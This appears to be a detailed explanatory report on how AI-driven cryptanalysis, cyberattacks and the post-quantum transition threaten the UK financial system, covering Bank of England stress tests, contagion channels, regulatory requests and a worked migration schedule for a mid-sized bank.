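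In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the technologist Christopher Soghoian argues that the secrecy leads to panic, which is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Citing Reuters, he writes that the NSA has also halted AI cryptography research at the laboratories and proposed rules for future work. He thinks a halt is unwise and will not work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has similarly argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

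There is a reasonable case for withholding details of an attack while most of the world still uses the method it breaks. But without those details, banks cannot tell which systems to fix first. A bank could start with the systems that use 256-bit curves, since a quantum computer would break those anyway. Replacing those curves with P-384 would be a poor use of money unless the bank needed a stopgap, because it would soon have to migrate again.

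### What did the UK authorities make of it?

The UK authorities largely endorsed the American assessment. Responding to the NSA's advice and not to the lattice papers, the NCSC advised organisations to act urgently, in line with its existing timetable. On 3 December a spokesperson for the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the NCSC agreed that the advances were not an immediate and widespread threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks*. The spokesperson added that the NCSC "has been ahead of this risk". Two days earlier, the PRA had told banks to prepare contingency plans in case advances in AI undermined their encryption.

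The NCSC called for urgency but kept 2035 as the date for finishing the migration, which is hard to reconcile with the plans of the AI companies that found the weaknesses to finish in 2027. The dates differ partly because young technology companies have far fewer old systems than a bank. But the NCSC set its timetable with quantum computers in mind, and attackers would not need to wait for those if they could exploit a weakness on ordinary computers. Outsiders cannot tell whether 2035 is still early enough without knowing what the companies found.

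### If AI can weaken the new methods too, why hurry?

AI has defeated one post-quantum candidate, HAWK, and found a theoretical weakness in the structure behind two post-quantum standards. A bank might reasonably ask whether to wait until the new methods have survived a few more years of attack by AI, because it could otherwise spend heavily on replacing its cryptography and then have to replace it again.

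The table compares the current methods with ML-KEM as of 5 December. For the older methods, the last column gives the size of quantum computer that recent designs would need.

| Method | Effect of AI research so far | Logical qubits for a quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-bit RSA | Probably within reach of large GPU fleets | Fewer than for RSA-2048 |
| RSA-2048 | No published practical attack | About 1,400 |
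| 256-bit elliptic curves | No published practical attack, but rumours of an undisclosed one | About 1,460 |
| ML-KEM | No cheaper attack at the key sizes in use | Billions, using the new algorithm |

ML-KEM has the clear advantage. A bank that delayed the transition because the new methods might have a weakness would keep using old methods with a known one. CIRG supports continuing the transition for the same reason, since delay would prolong reliance on systems that an attacker could break with far fewer quantum resources. Delay also gives attackers more time to record data and decrypt it later.

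The comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods, because experts have had much longer to study them. ML-KEM might have an undiscovered weakness that ordinary computers could exploit, which would leave a bank that had switched to it alone worse off than before. But nobody has found one, including Anthropic, which searched with a powerful model, and the newly disclosed weaknesses are in the older cryptography. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

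Much of the work a bank does to adopt ML-KEM would also help it move to a successor if ML-KEM failed. Before a bank can replace any cryptography, it has to find out where it uses that cryptography, which suppliers control it and which equipment cannot be updated.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking new cryptographic methods, because the world is still choosing them. For example, HAWK's designers could withdraw it with little harm in 2026, but replacing it after a decade of use in payment systems would have been very expensive.

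Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems on which public-key encryption depends. Two banks could then no longer agree on a secret key over an open network, and would have to deliver keys by hand or through a trusted third party. They could probably still sign payments, because some signature methods need only hash functions. No evidence suggests that this is about to happen, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on one family of methods for everything.

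### How can a bank guard against choosing the wrong method?

One protection is to combine an old and a new method, which cryptographers call a hybrid. Current versions of the main web browsers already do this when a website supports it. The browser and the website agree on one secret using X25519 and another using ML-KEM, then mix the two into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody breaks the old method within ten years and a 10% chance that somebody breaks the new one. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening would be 2%.

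X25519 and ML-KEM, the two halves of the hybrid, are not fully independent protections, since an AI model good enough to break one might also be good enough to break the other. A powerful enough quantum computer would also break X25519, leaving only ML-KEM. The hybrid is most useful before such a machine exists, when the main danger to ML-KEM is an unexpected attack that runs on ordinary computers. For longer protection, a bank could combine ML-KEM with a post-quantum method that does not use lattices. CIRG encourages hybrids built on different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

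Hybrid key exchange protects only the secrecy of messages. Most website certificates and other digital signatures still use the old methods, and payments depend most on signatures. A bank can sign a payment instruction twice, once with an old method and once with a new one, but the recipient must always check both signatures.

The other main protection is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method without rebuilding the systems that use it. If a bank has 400 applications that each contain their own encryption code, changing the method means 400 separate projects. If the applications all use one shared service, the bank can change that service and then test the applications, which is still a lot of work but far less. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability, rather than faith in any single algorithm, as the measure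 of readiness.

Cryptographic agility is harder to achieve in hardware. The NSA warns that it may be difficult or impossible to update the cryptography a device uses to check its own basic software. It tells buyers to check that new equipment has enough processing power and memory for future cryptographic methods, and to give priority to protecting these built-in checks. A bank choosing security hardware in 2027 would be wise to ask the same of its suppliers.

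Agility may also let an attacker trick the two sides of a connection into using the weakest method the system supports, so a bank needs to be able to turn off broken methods as well as turn on new ones.

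## When does a cyberattack threaten the whole financial system?

Most cyberattacks on a bank harm only that bank and its customers, but a few could stop the financial system from doing its basic work. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), published that March, sets out the FPC's method for recognising them. The method covers any operational failure, so the FPC asks the same questions about a failed software upgrade as about a ransomware attack.

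### How does the Bank decide?

An incident matters to the FPC if it could disrupt a vital service, such as payments, lending or insurance, badly enough to harm households and businesses across the economy. An attack can do this directly, for example by stopping payments, or indirectly, by disabling a bank or market that the service depends on. Attacks on small firms could also have a systemic effect if they disabled a dozen small lenders at once, or if people believed that all small lenders had the same weakness.

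The FPC starts with weaknesses inside a firm, which only the firm can fix. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, which failed immediately. The failure affected all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank was later fined £48.65 million. But other banks carried on as usual, so the harm was limited to TSB and its customers.

The committee then looks at features of the financial system that could spread one firm's trouble to others. Firms depend on one another through chains of contracts that nobody can see in full. Some essential services have only a few providers and no ready substitute. Many firms use the same software, suppliers or emergency arrangements. All of them need accurate data on time, because a bank that doubts its records may refuse to trade.

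The FPC has set no numerical threshold apart from its deadline for payments, so deciding whether an attack threatens the whole system requires judgement. A fault that would be harmless on a quiet morning could be dangerous just before markets close on a day of sharp price falls.

### How does one incident spread?

The Bank has names for three ways in which trouble at one firm reaches others: operational contagion, financial contagion and loss of confidence.

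Operational contagion means that one firm's failure stops others from doing their own work. In January 2024, a ransomware attack took down trading services at the securities platform EquiLend. Its clients then had trouble managing their risks and reporting to regulators, who lost part of their view of the market. Disruption can also spread when a firm suspects an attack on a partner and cuts the connection between them. This keeps out malicious software but also stops the business they do together.

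Financial trouble can spread from one firm to others when money can't reach the firms that need it. Banks use the payments they receive during the day to fund the payments they send, so a bank that stops paying leaves others short even if nobody has stolen anything. Collateral, the cash or bonds that a firm hands over as security, can get stuck too. A clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract, may ask a fund for more collateral when prices move. If the fund keeps its cash at a bank that can't send payments, the clearing house might declare the fund in default, even though the fund owns more than enough to pay.

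The Bank thinks an operational failure is most likely to cause financial instability through a loss of confidence. Firms can process payments by hand or borrow to cover a shortfall, but nobody can restore trust quickly. Customers of an unaffected bank may wonder whether it runs the same software as the one that failed, and withdraw their money before they find out. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) argues that this danger is greater with cyberattacks than with accidents. For some time after an attack, nobody may know who was behind it, whether it is over, or which records are still correct.

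A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt many firms without spreading from one to another. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed update that hit about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at UK high street banks. The Bank classes this dependence as a vulnerability of the system, not as a channel through which problems spread, because the same fault reaches all the firms at the start.

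### What happens if a large bank cannot send payments from midday?

This example uses invented numbers for five banks. Bank A is large, and the other four are identical. Every hour, each of the four is due to send £1 billion to Bank A and £1 billion in total to the other three, and to receive the same amounts back. Each has £4 billion in its account at the Bank of England at midday. On a normal day, it would still have £4 billion when settlement closes at 6pm. But at midday Bank A can no longer send payments, though it can still receive them.

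| Time | What happens | Cash at each of the four banks | Extra cash stuck at Bank A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Bank A's outgoing payments stop, and its staff suspect a software fault | £4 billion | None |
| 13:00 | The other banks notice that money is late but keep paying | £3 billion | £4 billion |
| 14:00 | Bank A warns the authorities that it may be under attack, and house sales begin to fall through | £2 billion | £8 billion |
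| 15:00 | A pension fund that keeps its cash at Bank A cannot send collateral to a clearing house | £1 billion | £12 billion |
| 16:00 | The four banks run out of cash and stop paying Bank A | None | £16 billion |
| 18:00 | Settlement closes | None | £16 billion |

By 6pm Bank A has failed to send £24 billion, and the other four banks have failed to send it £8 billion. The other four can still pay one another after 4pm because the settlement service can offset those payments. Nobody has lost any money. Bank A has £16 billion more in its account than it should, and may also have plenty of capital, but neither helps the other banks because they need cash that Bank A can't send.

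The four banks could protect themselves by refusing to pay Bank A from 2pm, but this would widen the disruption. Each would end the day with £2 billion, while £16 billion of payments to Bank A and its customers would fail instead of £8 billion.

They could also borrow from the central bank if they had suitable collateral. Adeney and colleagues cite a study by Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft of a similar case in the United States, where a cyberattack hit a technology company that served several banks. Those banks struggled to send payments over Fedwire, the US system for large payments, so other banks received less than they expected. The other banks drew on their reserves or borrowed, some from the Federal Reserve, and the shortage spread no further.

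The second day would be harder. If Bank A still could not pay, the other four would start the day with no cash and a queue of late payments. Wages would not arrive, and the public would start asking whether their money was safe. UK firms and authorities rehearsed a similar event in 2022, in a two-day exercise that simulated the paralysis of a major global bank.

### How long is too long?

The FPC first set an impact tolerance, or limit on disruption, for payments in March 2021. Under it, the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption.

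The time available therefore depends on when the disruption starts. Real-Time Gross Settlement, the Bank of England's settlement service, handles over £700 billion on an average day. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault stopped it for six hours. Settlement resumed at lunchtime and the backlog was gone by mid-afternoon, so the Bank reported that it had stayed within the FPC's tolerance. A four-hour outage in July 2024, which began with a fault in the international messaging network Swift, also ended in time. If the six-hour fault had begun at midday, as in the example, many payments would probably have missed the deadline.

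In March 2023 the FPC qualified the tolerance. It still expected the system to be capable of meeting the deadline, but accepted that rushing to meet it could sometimes cause more instability than missing it (Bank of England, 2023). It also accepted that a bank may be unable to recover until someone else does, for example when a shared payment system is down. Firms should prepare other ways to limit the harm in both cases. At the same meeting, the committee extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all kinds of disruption.

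The committee was thinking mainly of corrupted data, which can be worse than an outage. After an outage, a bank can restart its computers and send its payments late but correctly. Suppose instead that attackers have changed the account number in 400 of a bank's 200,000 payments, and the bank doesn't know which 400. If it sends everything to meet the deadline, 400 payments go to the wrong people, who may spend or move the money within minutes, and other banks' records become wrong too. If it sends nothing, 199,600 good payments are late. To find the altered payments, the bank needs a clean copy of the data, but its latest backup may contain the same changes if the attackers got in weeks earlier.

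The qualification makes the tolerance harder to enforce, since an unprepared bank could say it had delayed for safety. But a fixed deadline would push banks to send payments they had reason to doubt, which seems the greater risk.

### What have the Bank's stress tests found?

The FPC qualified its tolerance after a test of a similar problem. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an imaginary attack on retail payments, the everyday transfers that households and businesses make. With an insider's help, the attacker changes payee details at two firms at once, and the firms discover it outside business hours. Participation was voluntary, firms worked through the scenario on paper, and nobody could pass or fail. The Bank assumed the attack had succeeded, so the test did not measure how well firms prevent or detect intrusions.

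Much of the Bank's subsequent advice to firms was about coordination. It asked them to work out how they would make joint decisions at night or at a weekend, and to agree in advance who could decide if the usual industry committees were too slow. It also told them to test whether they could quickly move large numbers of payments to another system, since that system might not have enough capacity. For payments that would still be late, it suggested emergency cash or larger overdrafts. With these, a family whose wages had not arrived could still buy food and might be less inclined to panic.

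The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms use for large transactions with one another. In *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) report that participants worked through a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one, each of which cast doubt on the data used to settle transactions. Banks took part as providers of the services, while other participants, including insurers and building societies, modelled the effects on customers.

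Participants modelled scenarios well and had well-developed recovery plans, but most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's impact tolerance or of how disruption at their own firm could lead to instability elsewhere. This is worrying because the tolerance was already about three years old and the participants included firms that the Bank expects to think about the whole system.

The Bank of England launched a third test in April 2026 and will publish the findings in summer 2027. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes a scenario in which a cloud provider and other suppliers fail. Business Quarter reports that the Bank also plans to include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test. The FPC therefore issued its November warning before the Bank had published any test of an AI-driven attack or a failure of cryptography.

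The Bank and the industry also run exercises. In the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), firms and authorities practised responding to an infrastructure failure serious enough to require a total shutdown.

The Bank published themes from the two completed tests, but no recovery times or loss estimates. Outsiders can therefore learn which decisions cause difficulty, but not how close the system might come to a crisis.

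### Which decisions did firms find hardest?

In the 2024 test, firms disagreed about whether to keep sending payments during the disruption. Some chose to process none, because they thought that sending a few urgent payments by hand would make it harder to work out later which payments had gone through, and so delay the full recovery. Some also believed that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting one customer's payment ahead of another's.

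The FCA has since rejected that reading of its rules. When a disruption threatens financial stability, it wants firms to consider sending the most important payments first. It says this is unlikely to break the rules, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived is more likely to do so. Bank A's staff could therefore send the pension fund's collateral by hand before thousands of smaller payments, provided they could find it in the queue. Many firms may not have detailed enough data to identify such payments.

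Firms also had to decide whether to disconnect from shared systems. Disconnecting protects others if malicious software is spreading, but a firm that has cut every link can't send even the most urgent payment by hand. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest that firms find out whether they could keep a reduced connection for emergencies. A bank can't easily start this technical work in the middle of an attack, partly because large firms often have several connections to the same system for different types of business.

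Reconnecting may be the hardest step. Other firms will want an outside expert to confirm that a bank's systems are clean before they let it reconnect. Participants acknowledged that this could take longer than the FPC's tolerance allows. If they are right, banks may miss the end-of-day deadline in many confirmed attacks, however quickly they repair their own machines. The industry is working on a standard process for reconnection, which could save time by agreeing in advance what evidence everyone will accept.

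Meanwhile, customers would need cash to replace the money they were expecting. The banks in the test could lend to them up to a limit, but did not know enough about their customers' finances to say whether they could meet demand in a longer incident. Customers who could not borrow might have to sell assets quickly, pushing down prices for everyone else. Eventually traders might stop dealing because they doubted that their trades would settle. At that point, in the Bank's view, the operational problem would have become a market malfunction.

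### Has a cyberattack ever caused a financial crisis?

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. The Bank acknowledged in 2024 that no operational incident of any kind in UK finance had led to financial instability. Sceptics can reasonably question the concern, since banks have been attacked for decades without such a crisis.

The best-known theft happened over a weekend in February 2016. Attackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and sent false instructions over Swift to move nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole $81 million. This was a large loss for Bangladesh, but other banks kept making payments as usual.

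The attack on ION in early 2023 lasted longer. ION supplies software that brokers use to process trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The ransomware attack disrupted services to 42 clients, which began to come back online about a week later. Some brokers had to process trades by hand, and the US derivatives regulator published its weekly figures on traders' positions three weeks late. The total cost is unknown, but the market continued to work.

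The ransomware attack on ICBC Financial Services in November 2023 came closer to the kind of failure the FPC fears. The company is the US brokerage arm of a large Chinese bank and helps other firms trade US government bonds. After the attack, it disconnected from BNY Mellon, the bank through which it settled those trades. According to press reports at the time, it temporarily owed BNY Mellon about $9 billion, many times its capital, and its parent company had to put in more money. Its clients sent their trades by other routes over the following days, and Adeney and colleagues attribute the limited damage to the number of such routes in that market.

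Outside finance, attacks have been far more expensive. In 2025, one stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks and cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion. It did not endanger the financial system, which is consistent with the Bank's test because no vital financial service stopped.

The Bank says these attacks showed how disruption at one firm can spread to others, and that finance is becoming more digital, more connected and more dependent on outside suppliers. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, also points to a rise in serious attacks. The NCSC counted more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Those figures cover the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about banks.

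The sceptics are right that the record of past attacks should lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but it rules out less than it may seem to. If the chance of a crisis were 2% a year, there would still be a 60% chance of going 25 years without one. The damage stayed small because each attack hit one company, and others could work by hand, use another route or borrow until it recovered. The record is reassuring about future attacks only if those conditions still hold.

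### How could AI or a cryptographic break change this?

AI could make it more common for several firms to fail at once. Suppose two large banks each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing their payment systems on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if half of each bank's risk comes from a program they both use, and attackers who find a flaw in it attack both banks together, the chance of a double failure is about one in 2,000, or 500 times higher. Each bank's own risk is still one in 1,000, so a supervisor who examined them separately would see no change.

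In 2023, without much help from AI, a single criminal group used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, but it did not shut down their services. Stopping payments at several banks would take more work, because the attackers would have to adapt to each bank's systems. Frontier AI makes this kind of skilled labour cheaper. The attackers would also need a motive. Most criminals want to be paid and gain little from a general collapse, but a hostile government might time an attack to cause as much disruption as possible.

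Simultaneous attacks would also weaken the defences that worked in the past. Two banks may plan to use the same back-up payment system and each test it successfully, but it may not be able to handle both banks' payments on the same day. They may also need the same few experts to certify that they are safe to reconnect. Even so, firms could eventually patch a software flaw, so the crisis would probably last days or weeks.

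Disruption from a break in public-key cryptography could last much longer, because replacing the affected methods takes years. The break would also undermine the usual remedies. Moving payments to another system helps little if that system relies on the same digital signatures, and a bank must prove its identity to reconnect, normally with a digital signature.

In 2024 the Bank's staff mentioned quantum computing mainly as a threat to secrecy. Adeney and colleagues warned that attackers could use it to decrypt confidential financial data, and that leaked transactions or market positions could cause sharp price moves. Forged digital signatures would be more like the 400 altered payments, except that they could affect every bank at once and nobody would have a clean copy to check against.

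Banks could lose confidence in payment instructions much faster than the cryptography failed, even if forgeries were rare at first. If a credible announcement convinced them that someone could forge their instructions, each bank that delayed payments to check them would leave others short of cash, as Bank A did.

The FPC's tolerance is of little use in that situation because no bank could replace its cryptography by the end of the day. Banks would have to choose between stopping payments and accepting signatures they no longer trusted. With preparation, the few dozen banks that settle directly at the Bank of England could exchange secret keys by courier and keep paying one another using ciphers that a quantum computer would not break, but they could not deliver keys this way to millions of people who bank by phone.

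## What are banks and market infrastructures asked to do?

UK banks have a legal duty to keep their vital services running, but no UK rule sets a deadline for replacing their cryptography. Most of the requests in the November warning are supervisory expectations or advice.

### Which requests are legally binding?

The main binding rules are the PRA's and FCA's operational resilience rules, which took effect in March 2022 and have applied in full since 31 March 2025. A bank has to identify its important services, such as sending payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. It must also record the staff, technology and suppliers each service depends on, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. The board has to approve a written assessment of the results. Market infrastructures have similar duties under the Bank of England's supervision.

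A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for work the bank gives to suppliers. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB's main supplier was ready for the 2018 move of customer data, which failed.

Supervisory expectations describe how a regulator thinks firms should meet its rules. A firm can do something else if it can show that it still meets the rule. In July 2026, the Bank and the PRA announced a consultation on cyber and technology risk that would produce guidance of this kind. The consultation paper came out on 19 November, and its proposals were not final as of 5 December. UK regulators often allow two or three months for comments, so a final version is unlikely before spring 2027.

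| Type of request | Example | What can happen to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Operational resilience rules | Fines, limits on its business, action against senior managers |
| Contract | Technical standards of a shared payment system | The operator may disconnect it |
| Supervisory expectation | The November guidance, once final | Supervisors may press for changes or order an outside review at the firm's expense |
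| FPC judgement | Systemic firms should move faster than the national timetable | No direct penalty, but supervisors are likely to ask about it |
| Advice | The NCSC's dates for post-quantum migration | No penalty |

The resilience rules can still give advice legal force. If supervisors decided that a break in elliptic-curve cryptography was a severe but plausible disruption, a bank would have to show that it could keep making payments within its tolerance. That would be very hard if every payment depended on elliptic-curve signatures. Plausibility is a matter of judgement, but the events of early December make it harder for a bank to argue that such a break is implausible.

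### What should firms do about AI-driven attacks?

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury set out their requests in the joint statement of 15 May 2026. UK Finance lists the statement's five subjects as governance, vulnerability management, third parties, protection, and response and recovery. A joint statement cannot create rules, and this one's force comes from resilience rules that already existed. The word "require", which regalert.today's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) uses for these measures, is therefore too strong.

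The authorities want firms to find and fix more vulnerabilities, and to do so faster. A bank cannot test every patch at once, so it has to choose which flaws to fix first. Suppose its scanners report 900 flaws in a month and its staff can test and install 300 patches. If staff work in order of arrival, a flaw in the public website might wait two months. If only 60 of the flaws are on systems that an outsider can reach, staff can start with those and fix them all in the first week.

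A bank that patches 95% of its 2,000 servers within two days still has 100 unpatched ones, often old machines that staff are afraid to touch. The age of the oldest unpatched flaw that an outsider can reach is a better measure than the percentage patched. The bank should also count the outages its own patches cause, since a rise would suggest it is cutting back on testing. UK Finance describes the NCSC's advice as applying the basics consistently rather than focusing only on speed.

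Containment limits the damage when patching comes too late. A bank can divide its network into zones and remove access that staff and programs do not need. An intruder who takes over one laptop might then reach 50 machines instead of 5,000. These divisions tend to weaken as people add exceptions. For example, if a monitoring program has administrator rights in every zone, an intruder who controls it can bypass all the divisions.

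Authorised testers can check whether an attacker could get from an ordinary laptop to a firm's payment system. The UK has two programmes for such tests on financial firms' live systems, CBEST and STAR-FS. UK Finance reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for these tests, with an emphasis on attacks that disrupt several firms at once and leave less time to respond.

The May statement also encourages automated defences that use AI, because people may be too slow to stop an AI-driven attack. But a program that disconnects every machine it flags as suspicious could stop payments by mistake. A bank therefore needs to decide in advance which machines the program may disconnect without human approval.

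Recovery often takes longer than people expect. If a bank has 60 terabytes of payment records and can restore two terabytes an hour, copying them back takes 30 hours. An attack at 10am on Monday would keep the service down until at least 4pm on Tuesday, past the FPC's end-of-day deadline, and checking that the records were correct would add to the delay. The bank could buy faster equipment or keep a smaller clean copy of the current day's payments, but it will discover the problem in time only if it tries a full restoration. If it restores one application at a time, it can miss other problems, such as a backup that staff can open only through the login system the attackers have disabled.

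All of this costs money, so the authorities address boards as well as technical staff. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find. Monthly reports that show every item on track and never require the board to make a decision probably aren't useful. A better sign is that the board has at some point postponed another project to free staff for security work.

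### What do the NCSC's three dates mean?

The NCSC wants all large organisations, not only banks, to find out where they use vulnerable cryptography and make a migration plan by 2028, upgrade their highest-priority systems by 2031, and finish migrating by 2035.

"By 2031" is ambiguous. In its November Record, the FPC takes it to mean the end of 2031. But in a statement on 2 December, the NCSC told organisations to aim to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026). The article says the deadline has not moved, so the NCSC may always have meant the start of the year. A bank planning for December 2031 would then have a year less than it thought. If 2028 also means the start of the year, the plan is due in about 13 months. Working to the earlier dates would be prudent, since a systemic firm is supposed to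 be ahead of the timetable.

### How does a bank replace its cryptography?

A bank starts with an inventory of its cryptography. For each use, it records the method, what that method protects, who controls it and whether anyone can update it. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) points out that the inventory has to include suppliers' applications and connections to other financial firms as well as the bank's own systems.

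Scanning software can identify the cryptographic methods in use on a network, but it may miss a program that runs once a year or code inside a supplier's sealed device. A bank often discovers that its inventory is incomplete when an unlisted digital certificate expires and a service stops. It can find out sooner by checking 50 randomly chosen live connections against the inventory. If ten are missing, the inventory probably omits about a fifth of all connections.

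Next the bank ranks its systems by exposure. It considers how long the data must stay secret, what a forger could do and how long a replacement would take. The root keys that certify the bank's other keys belong near the top, as do the signatures on large payments. Systems with little exposure, such as the website where staff book meeting rooms, can wait until 2034.

Banks may be tempted to upgrade their easiest systems first. A bank with 300 systems could upgrade 200 simple websites and report that it was two-thirds finished without having protected any payments. It can guard against this by also reporting the share of its payments, by value, that the new methods protect. If that share stays near zero while the number of finished systems rises, the bank is working in the wrong order.

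Many of the systems at the top of the list will belong to suppliers, so the bank has to question those suppliers early. It needs to know which post-quantum standards a product will support and when, whether existing equipment can run them, and whether the supplier has tested the product with other companies' products. A supplier that calls its product "quantum-safe" but cannot name the standard, or will not put a date in the contract, is probably not ready. The bank then has to find another supplier or plan for a delay.

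The bank can then adopt the replacements. NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It had already selected FN-DSA for uses that need short signatures, and has since chosen HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. The table compares these algorithms with current elliptic-curve methods, using sizes for commonly used or smallest versions.

| Method | What it does | What its security relies on | Data sent each time |
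|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves (current) | Agrees keys, signs | Points on a curve | 64 bytes |
| ML-KEM | Agrees secret keys | Module lattices | 2,272 bytes |
| ML-DSA | Signs messages and certificates | Module lattices | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | Signs, mainly where speed matters little | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes |
| FN-DSA | Signs where space is short | Another kind of structured lattice | About 666 bytes |
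| HQC | Agrees secret keys if ML-KEM fails | Error-correcting codes | About 6,700 bytes |

The NCSC recommends the middle-strength versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for most purposes. SLH-DSA is slower and has much longer signatures, but an attack on lattice-based cryptography would not affect it. This makes it a good choice for signing software updates, which a bank might need in order to replace everything else.

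An old payment program may set aside exactly 256 bytes for a signature, the size of an RSA-2048 signature. It would cut off most of a longer ML-DSA signature, so the check would fail and the bank would reject a genuine payment. Testing the oldest equipment with the longest messages should reveal this problem before it affects customers.

A bank will have to run old and new encryption methods together for several years, because its partners will not all switch at the same time. During this period, two machines may fall back on the old method while the connection seems to work normally, so the bank can detect this only in its logs. If a bank uses the new method for 97% of two million daily connections, it still makes 60,000 with the old one, and it needs to know whether those carry payments.

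Finally, the bank cancels the old keys and configures its systems to refuse the old methods. It should then send itself a message with only an old signature and confirm that the system rejects it. A common failure is that the bank makes a temporary exception for a partner that is slow to switch, and nobody removes the exception. Another is that a back-up site still has the old settings, which staff may not notice until they need the site in an emergency.

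Banks may have to repeat the process if a new method fails, so they also need cryptographic agility. In *Cryptographic agility*, published on 3 December 2026, the NCSC warns that cryptography is "developing more quickly than we are used to".

### What would the schedule look like for a mid-sized bank?

The table shows a hypothetical bank with 300 systems, of which 40 are high priority. One of the 40 is its connection to a payment system that it shares with 24 other banks. The connection relies on security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store private keys. In this example, the bank finishes each job before starting the next.

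| Period | Work on the shared payment connection | Months |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2027 | List cryptography, rank systems, write the plan | 9 |
| October 2027–March 2028 | Question suppliers and sign contracts | 6 |
| April 2028–March 2029 | Wait for new security modules | 12 |
| April–December 2029 | Install and test them inside the bank | 9 |
| January–September 2030 | Test with the operator and the other banks | 9 |
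| October–December 2030 | Start using old and new signatures together on live payments | 3 |
| January 2031–December 2032 | Keep both until the slowest bank is ready | 24 |
| January–June 2033 | Operator tries switching off old signatures, then bans them | 6 |

The first six jobs take exactly 48 months, so the bank meets the 1 January 2031 date with no time to spare. If it worked only on its plan until the end of 2028, it would start live use in early 2032 and complete that stage at the end of March, three months after even the later reading of the 2031 date. A bank that waits for each official deadline before starting the next stage will probably be late.

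The bank could save time by questioning the supplier of its security modules in January 2027, while other staff compile the inventory, because it already knows that its payment connection matters. The earliest clear sign of trouble would be if the bank had not signed the order for the modules by April 2028, nearly three years before the deadline.

The bank cannot shorten the last 30 months alone, because only the operator can set a date for everyone to stop using old signatures. CHAPS, the UK system for large payments, set a precedent in June 2023, when all its participants moved to a new message format. The move happened two months later than planned, and changing a message's format is simpler than changing the cryptography that protects it.

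In *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, Meghji (2026) similarly argues that American banks' hardest deadline comes from Swift and foreign supervisors rather than from Washington. A British bank may likewise have to meet a network's technical standards before it has to meet any regulator's requirements.

To migrate the other 260 systems between the start of 2031 and the start of 2035, the bank would have to average 65 a year while still working with the operator on the payment connection.

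### How did the requests change after the report?

The authorities' tone became more urgent within a week of the FPC's warning. *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 30 November that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable. The article came out early on the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, so the Bank was pressing firms before the papers were public and may have had advance notice of them.

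On 1 December Katharine Braddick, the chief executive of the PRA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that banks and insurers should prepare contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography. Business Quarter reports that regulators were concerned about recent research, including Anthropic's.

Unlike a migration plan, a contingency plan has to work if a cryptographic method fails before the bank has replaced it. The bank might decide who has authority to shut down a connection, which payments it would still send, and how it would confirm them without the broken signatures. It could also exchange secret keys in advance with its most important partners. For a bank that will not finish migrating until the 2030s, such a plan may be the most useful thing it can complete in 2027. The bank could test the plan in a one-day exercise, telling staff to assume that elliptic-curve signatures can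 no longer be trusted and measuring how many payments they can still send.

The NCSC initially sounded calmer than the PRA. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the agency told organisations to keep migrating on the existing timelines. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed that business plans should include the necessary investment. On 2 December, after the NSA's warning, the NCSC called for urgent action from organisations with valuable data or critical systems, but kept the same timelines.

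The Bank went further that day, urging financial firms to move to post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible, according to a Reuters report retold in Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). It made the call at the first meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council, a new body of regulators and senior industry figures. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) adds that the migration is expected to include market infrastructures and essential suppliers such as cloud companies.

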